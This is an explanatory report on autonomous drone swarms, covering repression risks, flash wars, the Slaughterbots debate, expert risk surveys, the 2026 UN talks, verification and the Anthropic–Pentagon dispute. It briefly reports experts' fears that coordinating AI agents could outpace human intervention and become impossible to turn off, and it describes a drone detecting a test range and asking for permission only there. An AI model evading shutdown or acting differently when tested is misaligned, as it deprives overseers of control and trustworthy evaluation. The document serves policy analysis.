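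1. A government that represses its people needs many others to carry out its orders, and most of them will only go so far.
2. Drones under AI control have no such limits, and very few people could command millions of them.
3. AI that reads a country's messages could list everyone who opposes the government, so the drones would know whom to follow.
4. A government with both tools would therefore no longer depend on soldiers and police to obey it.

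Amodei calls this the problem of too few "fingers on the button" and applies it to democracies as well. US law restricts the use of the army against American citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a leader might get round such safeguards.

Soldiers' refusal to follow orders is a real but unreliable check on power. In August 1991, a Soviet special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. In Beijing two years earlier, a general refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the government sent other units.

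The second premise is not yet true. The OFFSET exercises had about one commander for every hundred robots. Even at that ratio, a million drones would need 10,000 commanders, and many more people to service the drones. Amodei assumes far more capable AI, which he thought might be only a year or two away. But a weaker version of his argument holds without such AI, because a ruler can pick 10,000 loyal commanders more easily than a million loyal soldiers.

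One objection is that a country facing conquest by drones could threaten nuclear retaliation. Amodei replies by speculating that powerful AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He makes a better point in a footnote, where he doubts that a government would use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect people whose own government uses drones against them.

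Another objection is that defenders would have drones too. Amodei answers that defenders would need comparable AI to match an attacker's drones, and that the leading country might use its AI to build better AI and extend its lead. Even if rival powers remained evenly matched, each could still repress its own population.

Amodei's remedy is to deny China advanced chips and arm democracies with AI, within limits. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, approach autonomous weapons with great caution, and perhaps have branches of government other than the executive help oversee them. The obvious objection is that this feeds the arms race. China can't tell whether an American drone army is only for defence, and would probably build its own. Amodei's belief in a runaway lead makes this worse, because it gives each side a reason to get ahead rather than just keep up. He says he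 sees no other way for democracies to defend themselves, which may be true but doesn't answer the objection.

Paul Scharre, whose work on swarm command appears earlier, disputes that there is an arms race. He told Rodriguez in an interview that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget, and he sees a competition over who can adopt the technology best. The small budget is only modestly reassuring, though, since cheap software can change how an army uses weapons it already owns.

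Amodei also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic supplies the US military and intelligence agencies. To his credit, he names AI companies themselves as a danger.

### A war that nobody chose

Scharre's best-known warning is of a "flash war". When one side automates its forces, he said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, others "have to go faster to keep up". Eventually each side's software reacts to the other's before any person can step in. Neither side can test this beforehand, because neither will share its software with the other. CNAS (2018), the think tank where Scharre works, adds that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that pause trading in markets. Scharre concludes that a minor clash could grow into a war that neither government wanted.

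The usual reply is that governments can separate slow political decisions from fast tactical ones. Software would decide which incoming drone to shoot down, and a president would decide whether to retaliate.

A simple model with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose one side sends ten drones by mistake, and each side's software answers every attack ten seconds later with 20% more drones than it faced. The 26th reply, after 4 minutes and 20 seconds, involves more than 1,000 drones. If each side instead answers with 10% fewer, the exchange dies out. The size of each reply determines whether the exchange grows or dies out, while the speed affects how long people have to react. A government can choose that size calmly, months in advance, which supports the idea of separation.

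But the software has to count correctly. If both sides set their replies at 90% and both overcount the incoming drones by a quarter, each reply is 12.5% larger than the attack it answers (0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125), and the exchange grows again without anyone making a political decision to escalate. The players in RAND's war game also made the strategic choices themselves, but the speed of their machines still led to escalation they hadn't intended.

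Keeping the two kinds of decision apart may also get harder as a war goes on. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, expect faster combat to create pressure to reduce people's role, because commanders may start to see them as a bottleneck. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania also applies the comparison with markets to software that advises officers. Because a person still makes each decision, an exchange would probably take minutes or hours instead of seconds.

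Physical limits make a flash war harder to fight with drones. Each side has a finite number within range, and people have to bring more when those are gone. Rodriguez writes in a summary of the interview that logistics slow physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. The warning about flash wars is therefore stronger for groups of software agents than for drones, although a few minutes of drone attacks could start a longer war.

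### Slaughterbots

In November 2017 the campaign group Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill people with a small explosive charge. A salesman claims that $25 million worth of them can kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists.

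Russell has studied AI for 45 years and spent more than a decade on ways to verify the nuclear test ban (*Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Issues in Science and Technology). His central premise is that there is no limit on the number of weapons that can be launched if they need no supervisor. In a reply to critics, quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), he and three colleagues wrote that a few people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of such weapons, and concluded that they could become weapons of mass destruction. Others have since proposed officially classifying swarms that way. Walsh, Russell and Tegmark had already warned in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons* that such weapons could kill thousands anonymously.

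Scharre called the film "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by CNAS (2017). Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that the film depends on four assumptions that range from questionable to "completely fanciful". Some of these assumptions have since held up better than others.

*Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.* Russia and Ukraine mass-produce small attack drones, but most are much larger than the ones in the film and are used mainly against soldiers and equipment. Russell and his colleagues pointed out that the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan, was already in mass production. It is a cheap precision weapon, but it is too big to fit in a palm.

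The claim that there is no effective defence was wrong in 2017 and still is. Armies jam drones and shoot them down, and Scharre noted that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. But jamming doesn't stop a drone that needs no radio link, such as the later V2U, and people in a crowded market have no wire to protect them.

*Governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists.* Russell (2022) argues that terrorists wouldn't need military weapons, because they could adapt civilian drones, and nobody could stop the software from spreading. Scharre largely agrees that terrorists can already get the basic technology. About a decade ago, Horowitz counted more than ninety militaries and non-state groups with drones, but fewer than a dozen had armed ones.

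Russell's case is weakest on the claim that terrorists can organise huge coordinated attacks. He told Scientific American that building a machine that finds and kills a person is "a graduate-student project". Even if he is right, somebody has to buy, store, charge and transport thousands of these machines, and the police could notice at any of those stages. Autonomy removes the need for pilots but not this other work, so the number of machines would not be "essentially unlimited".

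Critics also question the film's engineering. Small drones have small batteries, so attackers would have to release them close to their victims. One American research prototype of the time, weighing under 30 grams, became unstable near walls because they reflected its airflow. The objection that such small drones couldn't carry enough explosive to kill is weaker. Swiss government engineers tested a very small charge on a model head in 2018 and concluded that a victim would have little chance of surviving.

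The salesman's price is hard to believe. Killing half of a city of one million for $25 million works out to $50 per death, which has to cover an airframe, camera, computer and explosive even if every drone succeeds. But even at ten times the price, the attack would cost $250 million, which many governments could afford. The film is more convincing as a warning about states than about terrorists, who are its apparent villains.

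### The case for swarms

Supporters of autonomous swarms make two main claims. The first is that human approval can be too slow. Suppose 100 attack drones approach a town at 180 kilometres an hour, and its defenders detect them 6 kilometres away. The drones would arrive in two minutes, so one officer approving each shot would have 1.2 seconds per drone.

This is a good argument for automatic defence. The Defense Science Board accepted it for heavy missile attacks even after Patriot had shot down two allied aircraft. But it doesn't show that people must give up all control. An officer can give one order that covers everything crossing a certain line in the next ten minutes, and can keep friendly aircraft out of that area. The argument applies only to weapons that shoot down drones and missiles. The side sending a swarm to hunt soldiers usually chooses when to attack, so its commander often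 has time to check.

The second claim is that machines may make fewer deadly mistakes than frightened people. In 2015, the journalist Evan Ackerman asked whether armed robots could perform better in combat than armed humans and so reduce casualties. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* describes and rejects his version of the claim. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because waiting could be fatal, but designers can make a robot wait because it has no life to protect.

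It's a reasonable hypothesis, but there is no good evidence for it. A fair test would show the same ambiguous scenes, including people trying to surrender, to software and to soldiers under stress. The published details of real weapons are mostly about how they were trained. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises software trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals about nine hours of cinema film, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon that kills people. The comparison is a little unfair, since separately chosen images vary more than consecutive frames, but we can't infer much from the number of images alone about how often the missile would be wrong.

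Replacing a frightened soldier with a machine doesn't remove fear and pressure from the decision, because people still choose the machine's settings. One of +972's sources said Israeli officers lowered the threshold on days when they were short of targets. Machines may also make fewer mistakes on average but do more harm when they make one, because drones running the same software make the same mistakes.

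### Sceptics of the drone revolution

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that swarms will be powerful, which both the warnings and the case for swarms assume. It finds that in the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, air defences and jamming stopped many drones, and that drones needed support from other forces to be effective. The armies that suffered most had not learned how to hide from drones and shoot them down.

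Those wars mainly involved larger drones in much smaller numbers. Ukraine now builds so many drones that its army can lose most of them and still stop an assault, which makes drones more important than the study's title suggests. However, the study's argument about countermeasures was correct, and they have shaped the whole drone war. The sceptics still have the stronger case on swarms, which have played only a small part in Ukraine.

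### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a much wider group using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

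The experts considered 24 risks from AI. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant for example more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. They did this once assuming that current practices continue and once assuming practical, affordable safeguards. These are the five risks they rated most severe under current practices:

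| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance of catastrophe, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Multi-agent risk, which covers conflict or collusion between AI systems and failures that cascade through them, did not make the top five. Nor was it among the five most common choices when experts each named up to three main worries. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, named by 26.8% of experts. But every risk, including multi-agent risk, got at least a 5% chance of catastrophe from the experts who rated it, even with safeguards.

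Their comments suggest that the ranking may understate the danger. One expert described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in themselves. If a group of agents carried out a cyberattack, an expert might count the harm under cyberattacks. Another feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and could no longer "just turn it off". A third worried that agents would coordinate and exploit weaknesses faster than people could intervene. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack, although their speed was not the main obstacle to stopping it.

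The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. They also disagreed about who should be held responsible for multi-agent failures, including whether companies that provide computing power and data should be. Saeri and colleagues think the dispute over responsibility is about values, so more data would not settle it.

The percentages need caution because most of the experts specialise in AI risk, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. A loss of $100 billion also counts as catastrophic, so the 21% chance of catastrophe includes outcomes with fewer than a million deaths.

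None of the figures is an estimate for armed swarms. Autonomous weapons are in the same category as malware and biological weapons, and a swarm's internal failures would probably count as multi-agent risk.

### What expert opinion can establish

Experts who estimate the danger of a swarm of thousands have no past cases to count. Their estimates can be very uncertain even for events that have already happened. One expert in the Delphi study put the extra casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine at between 1,000 and 100,000. Agreement among experts wouldn't make such an estimate reliable, because they read the same reports and can all make the same mistake.

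Their opinions are more useful for working out how a swarm could fail and under what conditions. Scharre and Russell disagree sharply about *Slaughterbots*, but mostly over defences and organisation, both of which leave evidence. Wood and colleagues argue that critics should always specify which system they mean, since a flaw in one may not exist in another. For swarms, they ask what an armed drone does when it loses contact with the group, and whether anyone could follow a swarm's reasoning during or after an attack. An army could answer the first question by jamming a few dozen unarmed drones.

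## International rules agreed and proposed

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, let alone swarms. States have been discussing one for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from 1980 whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its members agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons, and in November they gave themselves two more years to turn it into some kind of instrument. Until they finish, commanders have to work out what the general law of war requires when they use a swarm.

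### What the law requires of a swarm's commander

International humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the most relevant duties: commanders must distinguish civilians from military targets, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. These duties are easier to meet when the commander knows what the target is, but a swarm's commander may know only the area, the time limit and the kinds of target.

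Under the rule of distinction, the commander needs good reason to expect that the drones will hit only military vehicles, but doesn't have to know in advance which vehicle each drone will hit. Whether the commander can expect this depends on the place as much as on the software. Suppose the software mislabels 1% of civilian vehicles as armoured ones. On a desert road with 50 armoured vehicles and two civilian cars, it would probably make no such mistake. On a road with five armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, it would mislabel about ten civilian vehicles, twice the number of real targets, so sending the same swarm there would be very hard to defend.

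*Proportionality.* Suppose the search area contains ten places where the drones might find a troop carrier. A strike would harm no civilians at nine of them, but would kill 20 at the tenth, which is beside a market. The average is two deaths per strike, which a commander might consider proportionate. Hardly anyone would accept 20 deaths, but if the drones found the carrier beside the market, no person would be there to reconsider the strike. The simplest remedy is to exclude the market from the search area before launch.

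Large numbers also make it less clear what counts as one attack. When Britain and Germany ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties, they declared that they would judge military advantage by the attack as a whole. On that view, a commander can assess the strikes of 100 drones as one attack. The value of destroying a whole brigade could then seem to justify striking the market, although nobody would have approved that strike by itself.

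The rule of precaution requires commanders to do what is feasible to check targets, choose weapons that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Nobody can call off a drone like Russia's later V2U, which has no radio receiver. A state could argue that recall was not feasible after launch, but the duty also covers the earlier choice of weapon. An army that has a swarm it can recall would therefore need a strong reason to send one it can't recall near civilians.

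### The text of September 2026

A group of government experts spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on the CCW text. They officially adopted it by consensus on 4 September, although the chair had to stop the clock so talks could continue into the early hours of the 5th. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

Under paragraph 25 of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from that December, an autonomous weapon could consist of several weapons and other components if they were "functionally integrated" and could find, choose and attack a target without human help. A swarm whose drones share data and divide up targets would fit that description as a single system.

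Before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the group's understanding of the final paragraph. According to a United Nations transcript, the test is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or main function. A drone that normally waits for an operator's order but can choose a target when its link fails would therefore appear to count.

The paragraph makes an exception for a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular enemy formation. The exception does not cover a class of targets, such as all armoured vehicles, from which the system chooses what to hit. It therefore covers some of the reported missions of Ukraine's Swarmer drones but not others. An operator who finds a trench with the scout drone has picked a specific target, while one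 who gives the drones a zone and tells them to engage any enemy position has picked only a class.

The exception could become a loophole for surveillance networks. If an officer approves 1,000 names from a list like Lavender's, spending 20 seconds on each, a government could claim that its personnel had chosen a specific group and that a swarm sent after those people was not an autonomous weapon. The phrase "have themselves determined", which In den Bosch used, counts against that claim, but it doesn't specify how much checking a person must do to determine a target.

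The text requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict, and it keeps responsibility with people. It is much less specific about what the person has to do. Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control, and that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has authorised beforehand. On that reading, marking an area on a map might satisfy the requirement for almost any swarm.

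#### What the experts took out

Earlier drafts were stricter. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that most states supported. The United States gave a different explanation for some of the gaps, which was that the group ran out of time. Delegates described these omissions in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting held days later:

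| Missing from the adopted text | Why it would matter for a swarm |
|---|---|
| A ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate or limit | The behaviour of a leaderless group is very hard to predict |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Investigators would need to trace which drone first labelled a bus as a target |
| Human authorisation of major changes to the mission or targets | Drones that replan in flight could widen their own task |
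| Legal review after modifications | One software update can change every drone at once |

The experts also limited the text to humanitarian law and cut its references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons.

Some of these cuts matter less because Additional Protocol I already bans attacks whose effects nobody can limit. But Türkiye, Israel and the United States are not parties to it. Türkiye also declared that "must" in the text refers only to duties each state already has. Repeating the ban in a new protocol would have bound any of the three that joined it.

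### Two more years

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Early on 21 November, the conference instead decided that a group of experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The group is due to meet in March and August 2027.

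The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open" (Anews). She is right, but the mandate adds no new restrictions in the meantime, and any state can block the result in 2028.

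### Where states stand

Russia sees no convincing case for new limits on autonomous weapons. Its delegate argued in September that existing law is sufficient, that these weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. If software chose the market in Velykyi Burluk as a target, Russia's own V2U drone is evidence against the claim about reducing harm. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the November talks to prevent stricter rules.

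The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Its delegate wanted more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review, and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on their practice. These questions are legitimate, and swarms make them harder, but a state could also cite them indefinitely to avoid a treaty.

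*China* supports developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that every state could accept. Its 2022 working paper describes "unacceptable" weapons as ones that are lethal, have no human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in unexpected ways. If a weapon must meet all five conditions, very few would qualify, so China might agree to ban very little. Even the later V2U, for example, is not known to learn in flight.

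Israel stressed that the September text leaves open the legal form of any instrument. It wants the discussion to stay in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where it can block a result it opposes.

European states disagree about binding rules. Austria, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland want them, and Austria argues that separate national interpretations would undermine the law. Norway and Switzerland would also accept a mix of binding and non-binding measures. France was willing to negotiate but also to settle for a mandate that everyone could accept, while Britain called for broad support without asking for a treaty. Ukraine, which uses armed swarms and has tested autonomous drones, either supported a new protocol or was open to one.

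Treaty supporters include Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and the Philippines. They argue that a decade of discussion has identified the problems and that armies are adopting the technology faster than diplomats are regulating it. Singapore's delegate made the best case for waiting, arguing that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons did not join.

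#### Why a majority was not enough

By September, 70 of the 128 CCW members supported moving to negotiations. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, including some outside the CCW (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so one determined opponent can block negotiations. Human Rights Watch accuses some states of "weaponizing" this rule in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The rule is also a large part of why Russia, China and the United States take part, since the other members can't outvote them.

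States vote in the UN General Assembly, and 163 of them supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in its First Committee in October 2026. A similar resolution received 156 votes the year before, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The Red Cross describes the 2026 vote as a call to negotiate an instrument, but an instrument can be non-binding, so the 163 states do not necessarily all support a binding treaty. The 2025 resolution only asked CCW members to finish their text "with a view to future negotiations" (UN General Assembly), and neither resolution obliges states to negotiate.

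### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, wants a binding treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects people cannot predict well enough, and those that target people. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defines the second kind as weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person.

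The ICRC doubts that software can reliably recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, whom the law forbids attacking. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Infantry assaults are a large part of the war in Ukraine, and an army short of soldiers will be reluctant to accept a ban on a weapon that could stop these assaults. Under the ban, the army could still use drones such as Ukraine's Pasika against an assault, because they wait for an operator's order before they strike.

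For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike these, a civilian object used by the military can return to civilian use before a weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians by the time of the strike. The limit would have ruled out the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, whether a person chose the station or software chose a propane tank there. Earlier drafts of the CCW text included this limit, but the July draft did not.

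Since 2021, the ICRC has also called for limits on how long, over how large an area and on what scale an autonomous weapon may operate. States may find these easier to accept, since CCW experts concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). To be useful for swarms, a rule would have to set one limit for the whole group, including replacements. If each of 1,000 drones may search 10 square kilometres for an hour, the swarm can search 10,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Lebanon. If its owner launches a fresh group every hour, the attack can last all day without any drone exceeding its limit.

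### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

In *Meet the future weapon of mass destruction, the drone swarm* (2021), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the American analyst Zachary Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He reasons that they could kill tens of thousands of people and that nobody could control them well enough to spare civilians.

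A UN commission's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction could include swarms, because it covers future weapons comparable in destructive effect to the known ones. The second reason is plausible for a swarm that hunts people in a city, but the first is a forecast. If half the drones get through and each of those kills one person, killing 50,000 people would take 100,000 drones. At the same rate, 1,000 drones would kill 500. Ukraine builds more than 100,000 drones in a month, but nobody is known to have launched close to that many at once.

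Any threshold would also be easy to evade. If the category began at 1,000 drones, an army could launch two groups of 600 and link them in the air. The label "weapon of mass destruction" would have limited legal force, because no treaty bans all such weapons, and separate treaties deal with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The main effect would be stigma, which could still make governments more cautious about building very large swarms.

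### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want binding rules could leave the CCW and write their own treaty, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No opponent could block the text, so it could include both of the ICRC's bans. But Russia, China, the United States, India and Israel never joined either treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia, so even members may not keep such a ban when they expect a war.

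South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against moving the talks or creating parallel rules, and Russia called other forums counterproductive. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, so its objection is not just an attempt to stall. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could still influence armies that don't join, by making it harder for companies to sell such weapons and for allies to use them in joint operations. That influence would be slow and matter least when a country is fighting for its survival.

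Panama mentioned Article 8 of the CCW as a possible middle course. It lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol, and enough states now support negotiations to do this. CCW conferences also work by consensus, however, so the majority could probably start negotiations without Russia's agreement but not finish them.

### A channel for accidents

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel addresses a problem seen in Payne's war games, where one side's accidental escalation looked deliberate to its opponent, but it doesn't restrict any weapon.

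A message that a strike was a mistake could stop a government from retaliating if the government believed it. It would have reason to doubt the message, since an attacker could send the same one to gain time. The message could also come too late, because two swarms reacting to each other could escalate within minutes, and officials might need longer than that to learn that their own software had made an error. Such a message is therefore more likely to prevent a second attack than to interrupt the first.

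### What the rules would cover

| Rule or proposal | Unit or group | Separate surveillance network | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law | The attack, however many drones take part | Indirectly, because commanders must check their targets | Mostly damage and records after an attack |
| CCW text of 2026 | Either, if the drones form one system | Only if it is part of the weapon system | Whatever each state chooses to disclose |
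| ICRC proposal | Unclear for limits on area, time and scale | Only if it is part of the weapon system | The kinds of target struck, but hardly the software |
| Kallenborn's category | The group | No | The number of drones, but hardly their links |
| US–China channel | Neither; it concerns incidents | Only if it causes an incident | Not applicable |

The largest gap in the proposed weapons rules concerns surveillance networks that identify targets. If a network passes targets directly to a swarm, the two could count as one integrated system. If the targets go through an officer first, the network is probably a separate tool, and none of the proposed rules would govern how it scores people or how long anyone must check the results. Humanitarian law does apply to the officer, but the file may not show that a phone has been matched to the wrong person. A rule for swarms would also need to cover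 where the targets come from, for example by requiring a check that does not rely on the network's own data.

### Verifying limits on software

Inspectors can count missiles or look for traces of a banned chemical. A limit on autonomy is much harder to verify, because a software update could let a drone that needed an operator's approval to attack do so without it later the same day, with no visible change to the aircraft.

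Reading the software would help inspectors check simple rules, such as a line of code that blocks an attack until approval arrives. It would help much less with a learned model that identifies soldiers. States are also unlikely to share the code or the model, because an enemy with access to a drone's software could learn how to deceive the drone. In September, Türkiye declared that the text should not be interpreted as requiring states to share source code or training data.

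Tests without access to the code are easier to arrange but also easier to cheat. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, and this went undiscovered for years. A drone could similarly detect that it is on a test range and ask for permission only there.

Some limits depend on hardware, which is easier to inspect than software. A drone with no receiver can't obey an order to stop, and anyone who recovers the wreck can see that it had none. Finding a receiver doesn't show that the drone would have stopped, because its software may ignore the order. Inspectors could therefore catch some violations of a rule that every drone must accept a recall order, but they couldn't prove that a state was complying.

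Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check individual attacks in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armed forces would record the sensor data and the operator's command for each attack, keep the record secret, and give an international body only a digital fingerprint of it. If a dispute arose, the body could ask for the record and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it.

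This protects military secrets and could show whether a person approved a particular strike, but not whether that person had enough time or information to judge the target. A state could also fake a record before submitting its fingerprint. The explosions would destroy many of a swarm's records unless the drones transmitted them first, though inspectors could at least look for a transmitter in the wreckage.

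## National rules, company limits and rules for software agents

A government can limit its own weapons without waiting for a treaty, and a company can limit what customers do with its software. These rules can take effect long before the CCW's next deadline in 2028, but the government or company that made them can also drop them.

### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve or watch each attack. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, the United States said that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement by deciding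 how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

An officer who sends twelve drones to search a road for armoured vehicles could therefore comply without seeing any target, as long as there was good reason to expect the drones to do what the officer intended. Much of the directive is about making that expectation reasonable. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes to its software. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from the operator.

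Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces start using them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases and ships against mass attacks, provided those supervised systems don't select people as targets. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent, but commanders are also most likely to want a swarm that hasn't been fully tested in those situations.

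The directive has no separate rules for swarms. If the Pentagon buys a swarm as one weapon system, the reviewers can examine it as a whole. But the Pentagon could also buy drones that have already passed review and link them later with new software. The requirement to retest should then apply, but the directive doesn't specify how many drones the test must include, and a test with ten would be weak evidence of how 1,000 would behave together.

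The directive is only department policy, so the defense secretary can rewrite it. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any changes to it. A law passed in December 2024 also requires the Pentagon to report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

The clearest change in 2026 concerned contracts. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth's order restricts what suppliers may forbid but does not change commanders' duties under the directive.

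In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The government also says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. But it has declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt an official definition of such weapons, so it is hard to tell whether a particular swarm would break the promise. The ministry accepts that people can exercise control by setting a system's limits in advance, which in practice is close to the American position. The 2022 policy has no separate test for swarms either.

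### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not object at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

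That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

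The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier having a veto. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential.

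Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. As under secretary, Michael is also one of the three officials who review new autonomous weapons before development.

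Michael had accused Anthropic of demanding a role in approving operations. He later explained that the company had offered in December to let the Pentagon call and ask for an exception to one of the limits. This would have loosened the limit, but an officer with two minutes to stop a drone attack would hardly have time to call.

The contract was also Anthropic's only way to enforce its limits. The company can't see what military users ask Claude, and it can't change a model or switch it off after delivery.

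#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. On 9 March the company challenged one designation in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The courts disagreed, partly because the laws define the risk differently.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
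|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without bad intent |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
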